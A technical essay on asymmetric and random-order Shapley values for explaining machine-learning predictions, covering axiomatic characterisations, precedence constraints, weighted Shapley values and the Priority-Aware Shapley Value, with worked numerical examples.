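Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, uses signed weights to show that a characterisation of random-order values needs monotonicity. A more recent machine learning paper, *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026), also includes monotonicity in its list of the four axioms and credits the theorem to Weber.

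The slip affects the argument for the method, because anyone who defends asymmetric Shapley values by their axioms has to defend monotonicity too. I think that is easy, since few people would accept an attribution of −1 for a feature that can only raise the output. The explanations that Frye and colleagues compute are unaffected, because their definition requires non-negative weights.

Signed weights are the only additional possibility. Take any rule that satisfies the three axioms, possibly with negative coefficients. The Shapley value's coefficients are all positive, so adding $c$ times the Shapley value, for a large enough $c$, leaves no negative coefficients. After we divide by $1+c$, one unit again flows through the network, and the random walk turns this flow into nonnegative ordering weights. The original rule is $1+c$ times the resulting random-order value minus $c$ times the Shapley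 value, so it is an average over orders with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative.

Besner (2019), in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, attributes the characterisation of this larger class to Irinel Dragan, who published it in 1992. Besner also describes a class that lies between it and the random-order values. It uses an axiom called positivity: no feature gets a negative amount if all the dividends are non-negative. (Some authors use "positivity" for the monotonicity axiom itself, which is a stronger condition.)

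| Axiom added to efficiency, linearity and null player | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| None | Averages over orders with weights that may be negative |
| Positivity, in Besner's sense | Rules that divide each dividend in fixed, non-negative shares |
| Monotonicity | Random-order values |
| Symmetry | The Shapley value |

Kubena and Franek's rules, which give each whole dividend to one member of its set, all satisfy positivity. The earlier example of a rule that matches no ordering weights gave $X_1$ the dividends of $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ but not that of $\{1,3\}$. In terms of marginal contributions, its attribution to $X_1$ is

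$$\phi_1(v)=[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)]-[v(\{1,3\})-v(\{3\})]+[v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{2,3\})].$$

The coefficient $p_1(\{3\})$ is −1, which is why the rule breaks the monotonicity axiom.

With three features, we can rule out negative coefficients by requiring that no feature's share grows with the set, but in general random-order values need a stronger condition, as Dehez notes. Suppose that there are four features. $X_1$ gets 1/2 of the dividend of each pair it belongs to, 1/5 for each set of three and 1/5 for the full set, and the other members always split the rest equally. No feature's share grows as the set gets larger. Now let $v$ equal 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. The dividends are 1 for each single feature, −1 for each pair, 1 for each set of three and −1 for all four. $X_1$ therefore gets

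$$1-3\times\tfrac12+3\times\tfrac15-\tfrac15=-\tfrac1{10},$$

although $v$ never falls.

### Giving up efficiency instead of symmetry

Game theorists have also explored what happens if one keeps symmetry and drops efficiency. Monderer and Samet (2002), in *Variations on the shapley value*, survey both directions. Just as quasivalues are the efficient probabilistic values, semivalues are the symmetric ones. (Frye and colleagues appear to have swapped their citations of this survey and Weber's chapter, since they credit the 2002 survey with relaxing symmetry first.)

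For a probabilistic value, each feature has its own probability distribution $p_i$ over the sets it might join. These distributions need not combine into a flow, so they may not come from any random order of the features. Without efficiency, the null-player axiom doesn't force the coefficients to add up to 1, because a rule that doubles every attribution still satisfies it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* therefore uses the stronger dummy axiom, under which a player that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount.

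Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) developed the theory of semivalues in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*. Symmetry requires $p_i(S)$ to be the same for all features and for all sets of the same size. The best-known semivalue apart from Shapley's is the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every set a feature could join. In voting, it measures how often a member's vote would decide the result if all combinations of the other votes were equally likely.

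In the three-feature example, each feature can join four sets, so its Banzhaf value is the plain average of four marginal contributions. For $X_1$ these are 0.20, 0, 0.40 and 0, which average 0.15. $X_2$ gets 0.225 and $X_3$ gets 0.425. The three values add up to 0.80, but the amount we want to explain, the prediction minus the average output, is only 0.75. The totals differ because the water entering a set in the network doesn't match the water leaving it. Every pipe carries 1/4, so only 3/4 of a unit leaves the empty set. Each single-feature set then receives 1/4 and passes on 1/2, and each pair receives 1/2 and passes on 1/4.

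The Shapley value is the only rule in both families, as *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) notes in a passage that identifies asymmetric Shapley values with random-order values. The flow condition makes this easy to check. If the coefficient depends only on the size $s$ of the set, we can write it as $p(s)$. The $n$ pipes out of the empty set carry one unit in total, so $p(0)=1/n$. A set of size $s$ has $s$ pipes coming in and $n-s$ going out, so

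$$s\,p(s-1)=(n-s)\,p(s).$$

Working upwards from $p(0)$ gives Shapley's weights, $p(s)=s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$. Shapley did not need the monotonicity axiom because these weights are positive without it.

For explaining predictions, efficiency seems more useful to keep than symmetry. If a semivalue isn't efficient, its global attributions are no longer tied to the model's accuracy, and symmetry still requires equal attributions for a cause and its redundant effect.

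### Can the theorem do without linearity?

Linearity is the axiom with the weakest moral appeal, according to Serrano, and economists have looked for ways to avoid it. In 1985, H. Peyton Young replaced linearity and the null-player axiom with marginalism, which requires a player's payoff to depend only on the player's own marginal contributions. Marginalism, efficiency and symmetry together again leave only the Shapley value.

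Khmelnitskaya set out to do the same for random-order values, using marginalism, efficiency, the null-player axiom and a different kind of monotonicity. This monotonicity axiom requires that player $i$'s payoff not fall if $v$ rises for some sets that contain $i$ and stays the same for all sets without $i$. With three or more players, Khmelnitskaya's theorem states, only random-order values satisfy these axioms. The theorem excludes the two-player case because a nonlinear rule can also satisfy them there. In Khmelnitskaya's example of such a rule, player 1 gets the smaller of their two marginal contributions and player 2 gets the larger of theirs.

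The theorem still fails if we require three players. A counterexample adds a third player who always enters last and gets $v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{1,2\})$, while players 1 and 2 divide the rest as before. Each payoff still depends only on the player's own marginal contributions and never falls when those contributions rise. The payoffs add up to $v(\{1,2,3\})$, and null players get nothing.

This rule is not linear. Let $v$ equal 1 for sets that contain both 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. Players 1 and 2 each contribute 0 to the empty set and 1 to the set containing only the other, so the payoffs are $(0,1,0)$. For $-v$, the contributions are 0 and −1, and the payoffs are $(-1,0,0)$. The two games sum to zero, so under a linear rule their payoffs would too, but they sum to $(-1,1,0)$. In effect, the rule puts player 1 before player 2 when their dividend is positive and after player 2 when it is negative,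 which no fixed ordering weights can do.

The gap in the proof is in the step that uses a third player. Khmelnitskaya chooses two players' contributions freely in every order and assigns the remainder to a third. But a player's marginal contribution has to be the same in all orders where the same players come before them, so most of the combinations the proof relies on can't occur in any game.

Besner's version excludes such rules with an additional axiom, "coalitional differential dependence". It applies to two players who achieve nothing unless both are present. When the dividend of a set containing both players changes, they must share the change in the same ratio whatever its size or sign. The counterexample violates this axiom because player 2 gets all of an increase in the dividend of $\{1,2\}$, while player 1 bears all of a decrease. Only the random-order values satisfy this axiom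 together with efficiency, zero payoffs in a game where every coalition earns zero, and Young's strong monotonicity (a player's payoff never falls if none of their marginal contributions do). Besner admits that the extra axiom is suggestive of weights. It comes close to assuming the fixed shares that would otherwise follow from linearity.

We have less reason to avoid linearity in machine learning than in economics, because averages over models and data points are common in machine learning. For example, with a linear rule, averaging the local attributions over the data gives the same global attribution as averaging the value functions first and then computing the attributions once.

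### The axioms don't choose the weights

All four axioms hold for every choice of ordering weights, so they can't be used to choose between weights. Frye and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that only certain weights incorporate causal understanding. Game theorists call the set of all attributions that these weights can produce for a given $v$ the Weber set.

The choice can't depend on $v$ either, since linearity requires the same weights for every value function. It can depend on other information, such as a causal diagram, the times at which measurements were made or an expert's opinion. Such information matters in what Lee and colleagues call the copier attack, where one contributor of data copies another's work. The two make identical marginal contributions, so symmetry gives them equal credit. Because $v$ doesn't show who copied whom, someone who knows has to put the original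 contributor first.

Further axioms can single out one member of the family, but they have to refer to this outside information. Lee and colleagues add three conditions to Weber's four and get a single rule, for which the user must supply a score for each player and a measure of how strongly each should precede each of the others. Axioms for strict precedence and for weighted Shapley values work similarly. An analyst who knows only that age comes before education can exclude half of the orders, but needs another principle to divide the weight among the rest.

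## How is known precedence between features turned into weights?

An analyst often knows several facts about which features come first, and together these can imply others. Suppose that age comes before education and marital status, and education comes before occupation. Then age must also come before occupation, even if nobody listed that pair. Marital status can enter at any point after age.

Mathematicians call such a relation a partial order. If one feature precedes a second and the second precedes a third, then the first precedes the third, and no feature precedes itself. The order is partial because it can leave some pairs unordered. We can draw it as a directed acyclic graph, with an arrow from each feature to the features that must come later. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. A loop would make it impossible to order the features, so if education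 and occupation influence each other, the analyst has to leave that pair unordered. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses all of the relations above in a larger graph of 12 census features. ChatGPT suggested the graph's 26 arrows.

A precedence-respecting ordering puts every feature after all those that must precede it. The four features above have 24 orders, and three of them qualify:

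- age, education, occupation, marital status
- age, education, marital status, occupation
- age, marital status, education, occupation

These orders pass through only 7 of the 16 possible sets of features. For instance, none of the 7 includes occupation without age. These sets are "feasible", which means that each contains every feature that must precede any of its members. The value function's values on the other 9 sets don't affect the attributions.

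A missing arrow in a precedence graph means only that the analyst imposes no direct requirement on the order of two features, whereas in a causal diagram it would mean that one feature has no direct effect on the other. The method can therefore work with a few known relations and doesn't need a complete causal model.

Some knowledge about order doesn't fit into such a graph. In the glove game, suppose Bob can't enter first but may follow either Ann or Cara. An arrow to Bob from either of them would be too strict. Four orders remain, and averaging over them gives Ann 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, instead of 2/3 and 1/6. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) reports these numbers for comparison with a division it obtains by solving linear equations instead of averaging over orders.

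### Equal weight on every permitted order

Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed the standard way to turn a partial order into weights in 1992. If $L$ is the number of precedence-respecting orderings, the weights are

$$w(\pi)=\begin{cases}1/L & \text{if } \pi \text{ respects the precedence relation,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The resulting attribution is the Faigle–Kern value, also known as the precedence Shapley value. Without constraints, it is the ordinary Shapley value. In the earlier three-feature example with $X_1$ before $X_2$, it gives $(0.267, 0.083, 0.400)$.

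Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, study a model that predicts relapse-free survival for patients with colorectal cancer. They require the genes to come before the state of the disease, because the genes can affect survival through it. The confounders (age, gender and tumour location) can come anywhere in the order. With only one confounder, the permitted orders would match those in the three-feature example. The disease state's marginal contribution would then get a weight of 1/3 when only the genes precede it and 2/3 when the confounder does too.

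In general, let $L(A)$ be the number of permitted orders of the features in a set $A$. If $S$ and $S\cup\{i\}$ are both feasible, the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede feature $i$ is

$$q_i(S)=\frac{L(S)\,L(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\}))}{L(N)}.$$

The members of $S$ can enter in $L(S)$ ways, then $i$ enters, and the remaining features can follow in $L(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\}))$ ways. Van de Wiel and colleagues prefer this set-based version because there are usually far fewer sets than orders.

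Faigle and Kern also characterised their value with axioms. They kept efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, but replaced symmetry with hierarchical strength. This axiom requires that, in the simple game $u_T$ from the proof of Shapley's theorem, the members of any feasible $T$ share the payoff of 1 in proportion to the number of permitted orders in which each of them comes last in $T$. According to *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, ordinary symmetry is too weak to replace hierarchical strength, because other rules would then also satisfy the axioms.

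This axiom assumes most of what it is supposed to justify. A random-order value gives each member of $T$ its probability of coming last, so an axiom that counts the permitted orders equally already gives them equal weights. Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2015) note in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints* that Faigle and Kern give no reason for using hierarchical strength rather than another measure.

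### An axiom that excludes the forbidden orders

Lee and colleagues separate the precedence constraint from the choice of weights. Their maximal-support axiom, which also concerns the games $u_T$ with a feasible $T$, requires that a feature get nothing if it must precede another member of $T$. They prove that a rule satisfies this axiom and Weber's four (efficiency, linearity, null player and monotonicity) exactly when it is a random-order value that gives weight only to orderings that respect precedence.

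One direction is immediate, because if all the weight is on permitted orders, a feature that must precede another member of $T$ never comes last in $T$ and so gets nothing.

For the other direction, the rule is a random-order value by Weber's theorem. Suppose it gives positive weight to a forbidden order. In that order, some feature $j$ enters before at least one of the features that must precede it. Let $k$ be the last of these required features to enter, and let $T$ consist of $j$ and everything that must precede $j$. This set is feasible, and $k$ enters last among its features. Feature $k$ therefore gets a positive amount in $u_T$, although it must precede $j$. This contradicts the axiom, so no forbidden order has positive weight.

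The theorem does not determine the weights on the permitted orders. In the three-feature example, $X_1$ can still receive any value from 0.20 to 0.40, and $X_3$ any value from 0.25 to 0.50.

### Causes first or effects first?

An analyst who knows which features cause which must still decide whether causes enter before or after their effects. Frye and colleagues define weights for both cases. Distal weights are equal on all orders in which every known cause precedes its known effects. Proximate weights are equal on all orders in which the effects come first. If no causal relations are known, both give the ordinary Shapley value.

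Distal and proximate weights measure different things. Suppose a model predicts income from age and education. With distal weights, we first measure how much learning a person's age changes the expected prediction, and then how much learning their education changes it further. With proximate weights, we start with education and then measure what age adds. If age affects the prediction only through education, it can get a large attribution under distal weights but gets none under proximate weights.

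In the three-feature example, $X_1$ gets 0.267 under distal weights and 0 under proximate weights. Neither value is a better estimate of a single "true" importance.

Questions about discrimination often call for placing effects before their causes. A college may consider it fair for gender to affect admission through applicants' choice of department, but not in other ways. Frye and colleagues therefore put department before gender, so that gender gets credit only for what it adds when the department is already known. They tested this on synthetic admissions data. The analyst has to decide which pathways are acceptable, because that can't be determined from the data.

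### Ordered blocks

A simple kind of precedence relation divides the features into blocks and requires every feature in one block to enter before any feature in the next. Features in the same block can enter in any order. The *shapr* software takes an ordered list of blocks as input. In an example by Jullum and colleagues, a model predicts daily bike rentals from seven features. The date comes first, then two season features, then four weather features. Of the 5,040 orders, $1!\times2!\times4!=48$ are permitted, and only 20 of the 128 possible subsets of features occur in them.

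With equal weights, each block gets ordinary Shapley values, computed as if all earlier blocks were known. The season block, for example, starts from the expected prediction given the date.

If only one feature is known to be an ancestor of the others, it can form the first block by itself. Its attribution is $v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)$, and the remaining features get the ordinary Shapley values of the value function $v'(S)=v(S\cup\{1\})$. *Beyond Shapley* uses this to compute asymmetric Shapley values by computing ordinary ones.

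At the other extreme, every block contains one feature, which leaves a single order. In a time series, each reading then gets credit for what it adds to all the earlier ones:

$$\phi_t=v(\{1,\dots,t\})-v(\{1,\dots,t-1\}).$$

Frye and colleagues suggest that a fully specified causal graph might also leave just one order. A graph does this only if its arrows connect all the features in a single chain. In the three-feature example we know the whole causal graph, but no arrow connects $X_3$ to the other features, so three orders remain.

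Blocks are convenient, but they can impose orderings that the analyst doesn't know to be true. Suppose we put $X_1$ in a first block and $X_2$ and $X_3$ in a second. This correctly puts $X_1$ before $X_2$, but it also puts $X_1$ before $X_3$, though the two have no causal connection. The attributions become $(0.200, 0.075, 0.475)$, so $X_1$ loses a quarter of its credit. Blocks can also leave out known orderings. For the census data, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race in the first block and everything else in the second, which ignores that education usually comes before occupation.

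### What the attributions in a block add up to

Suppose that all features in a set $U$ enter before all features in a set $V$, and that $U$ and $V$ together contain every feature. Then the attributions in each block have a fixed sum:

$$\sum_{i\in U}\phi_i=v(U)-v(\emptyset),\qquad \sum_{i\in V}\phi_i=v(N)-v(U).$$

This follows from the same cancellation as efficiency. In every permitted order, the features in $U$ enter first, so their contributions sum to $v(U) - v(\emptyset)$, and the contributions of the features in $V$ sum to $v(N) - v(U)$. Any weighted average over these orders therefore gives the same two totals. The weights inside the blocks only affect how each block's total is divided among its features.

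In the three-feature example, let $U=\{1,3\}$ and $V=\{2\}$. The order 1, 3, 2 gives 0.20 to $X_1$ and 0.45 to $X_3$, and the order 3, 1, 2 gives 0.40 to $X_1$ and 0.25 to $X_3$. Both pairs add up to 0.65, which is $v(\{1,3\})-v(\emptyset)$.

The argument holds only if every permitted order passes through the set $U$. If we only require $X_1$ to enter before $X_2$, $X_3$ can enter between them, and the total for $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.50, depending on the order.

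Frye and colleagues use the block sums for feature selection, to find features that a model can do without. For a classifier, the global attributions in $V$ add up to the accuracy that the model loses when we average over the features in $V$ instead of observing them. (Accuracy here again means the accuracy of labels picked at random according to the model's probabilities.) If the loss is small, the analyst may be able to drop all of $V$ without first training a new model on $U$ to check.

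This works exactly if the original model gives the true probability of each class. Averaging these probabilities over the features in $V$, given those in $U$, produces the true probabilities given $U$ alone, which a perfect model trained on $U$ would also produce. With real models, the two results can differ. In a simulation with a quadratic effect, van de Wiel and colleagues found that averaging over the missing features captured the effect correctly, but models refitted on subsets of the features did not. In such cases, the block sum can underestimate how much accuracy a retrained model would lose.

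An analyst who only wants the total for a block can calculate $v(U)$ without computing attributions. Attributions are more useful when there are many possible cut-offs. In a time series, the sum of the first $t$ attributions gives the accuracy gained from the first $t$ readings, so one set of attributions covers every $t$. Frye and colleagues compared these sums with the accuracy of separately trained models on recordings of brain activity.

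When $V$ contains several features, each of them sometimes enters before the others, so its attribution usually differs from the accuracy lost by dropping that feature alone. The two would be equal if the feature always came last.

### Equal weights are also a choice

Giving every permitted order the same weight adds an assumption to what the analyst knows. It is the distribution we get if we draw orders uniformly at random and discard those that break the constraints. We could instead build an order one feature at a time, each time picking at random from the features whose predecessors have all entered. This seems just as neutral, but it can give different weights.

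In the three-feature example with $X_1$ before $X_2$, either $X_1$ or $X_3$ can enter first, each with probability 1/2. If $X_3$ enters first, the rest of the order is fixed, so 3, 1, 2 gets weight 1/2. If $X_1$ enters first, either of the others can follow with equal probability, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 get weight 1/4 each. To make the three orders equally likely, $X_1$ would have to enter first with probability 2/3, because two of the three orders start with it.

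We can also build the order from the back, by first picking the last feature from those that don't have to precede any other. This gives a third set of weights.

| Method | Weights on 1, 2, 3 / 1, 3, 2 / 3, 1, 2 | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.083 | 0.400 |
| Built from the front | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.300 | 0.088 | 0.363 |
| Built from the back | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.425 |

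Lee and colleagues encountered this problem when they extended a method for graded priorities to general graphs. The method builds each order from the last feature to the first. With equal priorities, the extended version didn't reproduce the Faigle–Kern value. They corrected this by multiplying each order's weight by the number of candidates at every step, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1.

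The methods can differ much more in larger models. Suppose a model uses a patient's sex and 100 readings taken one after another. The readings have to enter in sequence, but sex can enter at any point, so there are 101 permitted orders. With equal weights, sex is equally likely to enter at each position. If we build the order from the front, sex enters first with probability 1/2 and is among the first four features with probability 15/16. If we build it from the back, sex enters last with probability 1/2. The analyst has the same knowledge in all three cases, but sex usually gets credit for what it adds to many readings with equal weights, to very few when we build from the front, and to nearly all of them when we build from the back.

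Another drawback of equal weights, Algaba and colleagues point out, is that a player who contributes nothing can change how the others divide the proceeds. In their example, two players earn 1 if they cooperate, and each gets 1/2. If a third player who adds nothing must enter after the first, the first player's share falls to 1/3 and the second player's rises to 2/3. As the chain of such players after the first grows, the first player's share approaches zero.

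The same thing can happen with features. Suppose a model outputs $x_1x_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent fair coins that both came up 1. Each feature gets 0.375. Now we add a column $X_2$ that the model doesn't use, a noisy copy of $X_1$ that must enter after it. $X_2$ gets 0 because it adds no information once $X_1$ is known. But $X_1$ falls to 0.333 and $X_3$ rises to 0.417, because $X_1$ now enters before $X_3$ in two of the three permitted orders.

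Algaba and colleagues propose a different rule to avoid this. It splits the dividend of each feasible set by counting only the permitted orders of that set's own members, and it defines dividends using only feasible sets. In the original three-feature example, the rule gives $(0.300, 0.083, 0.367)$.

Building orders from the front avoids the problem too. If neither a feature nor anything that must follow it adds anything, it may delay the useful features, but it doesn't affect which of them is likely to enter next. However, the resulting weights depend on whether we build the order from the front or the back. Equal weights don't depend on direction, because reversing all the permitted distal orders gives exactly the permitted proximate ones.

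These methods give the same weights when features are grouped into ordered blocks, because every remaining feature in the current block is always available, whether orders are built from the front or the back. The choice of method therefore doesn't affect the census and brain-activity experiments by Frye and colleagues. Their admissions experiment leaves the position of the test score open, so the methods can give different attributions there. The methods still give gender zero if it adds nothing once the department is known, since it then adds nothing in any permitted order.

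## How can graded priorities be turned into weights?

A precedence relation either requires one feature to come before another or allows both orders, so it can't express degrees of confidence. An analyst may be fairly confident that one feature influences another, or may trust some measurements more than others. The oldest way to use such knowledge is to give each feature a weight that makes it more or less likely to come late in the order.

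### Weighted Shapley values

Shapley proposed the weighted version of his value in his 1953 doctoral thesis, and Kalai and Samet (1987) developed the theory in *On weighted Shapley values*. Their examples include two partners in a project, one of whom has to work harder, and two delegates whose constituencies differ in size. An equal split would ignore these differences.

Each feature $i$ gets a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and the features in a set divide its dividend in proportion to their weights:

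$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j\in T}\lambda_j}\,d(T).$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. In the three-feature example, suppose $X_2$ has a weight of 2 and the other features each have a weight of 1.

| Set | Dividend | To $X_1$ | To $X_2$ | To $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 | | |
| 2 | 0.25 | | 0.250 | |
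| 3 | 0.25 | | | 0.250 |
| 1, 2 | −0.20 | −0.067 | −0.133 | |
| 1, 3 | 0.20 | 0.100 | | 0.100 |
| 2, 3 | 0.25 | | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.20 | −0.050 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.383 |

We can get the same attributions from ordering weights. We build each order from the back, at each step picking one of the remaining features with probability proportional to its weight. $X_2$ comes last with probability 2/4. If it does, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are equally likely to come just before it, so the orders 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 get weight 1/4 each. Here are the weights of all six orders.

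| Order | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

$X_1$ contributes 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40 in the first three orders and nothing in the others, so it gets $0.20/6+0.20/4+0.40/4=0.183$, as before. In general, the weight of an order is

$$w(\pi)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_k}}{\lambda_{\pi_1}+\dots+\lambda_{\pi_k}}.$$

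The two methods agree because the whole dividend of a set $T$ goes to whichever member comes last. We build the order from the back, so that member is the first one we pick from $T$. All the members of $T$ are still available when we pick it, so it is $i$ with probability $\lambda_i/\sum_{j\in T}\lambda_j$.

Weighted Shapley values are a small part of the family of random-order values, with nine free parameters for ten features, compared with 4,097 for the whole family. Kalai and Samet single them out by adding a "partnership" axiom to efficiency, additivity, monotonicity and the null-player axiom. Features are partners if knowing only some of them never changes $v$, like two halves of a code that mean nothing separately. The axiom requires partners to divide their joint credit in the same proportions whatever the rest of the model looks like. Kalai and Samet stress that these axioms don't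 determine which weights to use, and suggest that players' weights should reflect things like bargaining ability, patience or past experience.

### Why a larger weight can lower an attribution

Doubling the weight of $X_2$ reduces its attribution from 0.208 to 0.183. $X_2$ gains 0.042 because it now gets 2/3 rather than 1/2 of the positive dividend it shares with $X_3$. But it also takes a larger share of two negative dividends, each of which lowers its attribution by 0.033. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are substitutes, and the one that comes later gets less. As the weight of $X_2$ rises from almost zero to a very large number, its attribution falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.10. $X_3$ doesn't overlap with the other features, and doubling its weight instead raises its attribution from 0.408 to 0.450.

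Dehez credits Guillermo Owen with first noticing that a larger weight can reduce a player's payoff, and calls this embarrassing for anyone who interprets the weights as bargaining ability. In *A Note on the Shapley Value* (1968), Owen suggested interpreting them as slowness to reach a decision.

Kalai and Samet describe a random process in which features with larger weights tend to arrive later. Each feature arrives independently at a random time between 0 and 1, and feature $i$ arrives before time $t$ with probability $t^{\lambda_i}$. A feature with weight 1 is equally likely to arrive at any time. A feature with weight 2 arrives at the later of two such times, as if we had stored it in two columns and could use it only after both had arrived. They use the same idea to justify weighting delegates by the size of their constituencies. If a delegate can act only when all of their constituents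 are present, these weights give the delegate the sum of the constituents' ordinary Shapley values.

Raising a feature's weight makes it arrive later without changing when the other features arrive, so the set of features before it can grow but not shrink. Whether the feature's attribution increases depends on how its marginal contribution changes as that set grows. The contribution of $X_3$ never falls, but the contribution of $X_2$ drops from 0.25 to 0.05 if $X_1$ has already arrived.

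A value function is convex if no feature's marginal contribution shrinks as the set it joins grows. Dehez reports a 1992 proof by Monderer, Samet and Shapley that convex value functions are the only ones for which raising a player's weight (here, a feature's) can never reduce its payoff. Features with overlapping information violate convexity, so we can't expect it to hold for on-manifold explanations of correlated data.

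A list of weights is also incomplete without the direction in which we build the order. If we build from the front, picking features with probability proportional to weight, a larger weight makes an early place more likely. With the weights (1, 2, 1), this gives $(0.083, 0.233, 0.433)$. Building from the back with the inverted weights (1, 1/2, 1) gives a slightly different result, $(0.087, 0.227, 0.437)$. Kalai and Samet prove that with three or more players, a rule built from the front matches one built from the back only if both are the ordinary Shapley value.

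### Weights of zero

A feature with zero weight gets nothing from any dividend that also involves a feature with positive weight, so it must come before all such features. If only $X_1$ has zero weight and the other two have equal weights, the attributions are $(0.200, 0.075, 0.475)$. We found the same numbers earlier by putting $X_1$ in a block of its own.

When two features have zero weight, the formula divides zero by zero. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ both have zero weight. $X_3$ then comes last and gets 0.50, which leaves 0.25 for the other two. If we treat the zeros as the limit of small positive weights, the result depends on how fast each weight shrinks.

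| How the weights shrink | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same rate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| $X_1$ much faster | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| $X_2$ much faster | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Dehez considers it natural to treat zero-weight players equally, as in the first row. Kalai and Samet instead let the user decide how to treat them, by combining ordered blocks with positive weights inside each block. A feature in an earlier block has zero weight relative to every feature in a later one, and its weight matters only within its block. Kalai and Samet also show that ordinary positive weights can approximate any such system as closely as we like.

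Blocks can't represent every precedence relation. For example, if the three orders that put $X_1$ before $X_2$ have equal weights, $X_1$ and $X_3$ divide the dividend of $\{1,3\}$ 1:2, so they must share a block. $X_2$ and $X_3$ divide the dividend of $\{2,3\}$ 2:1, so they must share a block too. That would put $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same block and give $X_1$ part of the dividend of $\{1,2\}$, but $X_1$ gets none of it.

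### Adding weights to a precedence graph

The Priority-Aware Shapley Value takes any precedence graph and a weight for each feature. Lee and colleagues designed it to include both the Faigle–Kern value and the weighted Shapley value. The graph excludes orders the analyst knows are wrong, and the weights express softer considerations such as trust, cost or legal risk. A less trusted feature gets a larger weight, so it usually enters later, when more of the other features are already present. The feature then loses credit for information it duplicates but can still receive credit for what it adds.

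To build an order from the back, we can only pick features that don't have to precede any of those still unplaced. Let $A(S)$ be the set of these available features in $S$, and let $S_k$ contain the first $k$ features of the order $\pi$. For each permitted order, the weight is

$$w(\pi)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{n}|A(S_k)|\,\frac{\lambda_{\pi_k}}{\sum_{j\in A(S_k)}\lambda_j}.$$

The fraction is the same as in a weighted Shapley value, except that it includes only the available features. The factor $|A(S_k)|$ is the number of available features. If all the weights are equal, the fraction is $1/|A(S_k)|$, which cancels this factor, so every permitted order gets the same weight.

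Without the counting factor, equal priorities would give the unequal weights we got earlier by building orders from the back. In the three-feature example with $X_1$ before $X_2$, the analyst would have to assign $X_2$ a priority of 2 to make the three permitted orders equally likely, despite having no reason to single it out. With the factor, priorities of (1, 2, 1) give the following result.

| Order | Product of fractions | Product of counts | Final weight |
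|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.4 |

The attributions are $(0.280, 0.090, 0.380)$. This time the larger weight on $X_2$ raises its attribution, from 0.083 with equal weights to 0.090. $X_1$ already precedes $X_2$ in every permitted order, so placing $X_2$ later only makes it follow $X_3$ more often, and $X_2$ has its full effect only when it follows $X_3$.

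A drawback of the counting factor is that the priorities are no longer the odds of picking each feature. $X_2$ has twice the priority of $X_3$, but it comes last four times as often (probability 0.8 versus 0.2). Even with equal priorities, it would come last twice as often, because more of the permitted orders end with $X_2$.

Lee and colleagues show that only this formula meets the following conditions. The attribution must be a random-order value that uses only permitted orders. This condition follows from Weber's axioms and the maximal-support axiom. The weight of an order must be a product with one term per step. Each term must consist of a choice factor, proportional to the priorities of the available features, and a state factor, which depends on the graph and the features still unplaced. Finally, equal priorities must give all permitted orders equal weight.

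These last conditions are about the ordering weights themselves, so they are harder to defend as principles of fair attribution than Weber's axioms. The uniqueness also depends on assuming that the state factor doesn't change with the priorities. Without this assumption, other formulas qualify. For example, we could pick each available feature with probability proportional to its priority times the number of permitted orders of the features that would remain. This rule also gives the Faigle–Kern and weighted Shapley values as special cases, but it can differ from the Priority-Aware value in a graph with four features and one arrow. I think the Priority-Aware value is a convenient way to combine two existing methods, rather than the only correct way to do so.

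### When an extreme weight acts like a new arrow

If a feature's priority becomes very large, we pick it as soon as it is available, which puts it as late as the graph allows. Sometimes this is equivalent to adding arrows to the graph. Lee and colleagues prove this for a feature that doesn't have to precede any other. In the example, a very large priority for $X_2$ always puts it last, as if we had drawn an arrow from $X_3$ to $X_2$, and the attributions become $(0.300, 0.100, 0.350)$. Lee and colleagues also prove the equivalence for ordered blocks, where very large priorities for some features in a block split it into two consecutive blocks.

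In other cases, no set of arrows has the same effect. Suppose that $X_1$ gets the very large priority instead. It still has to come before $X_2$, so it becomes available only after we place $X_2$. If we place $X_3$ last, $X_2$ goes just before it and we get the order 1, 2, 3. If we place $X_2$ last, $X_1$ goes just before it and we get 3, 1, 2. The order 1, 3, 2 disappears, and the other two get weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

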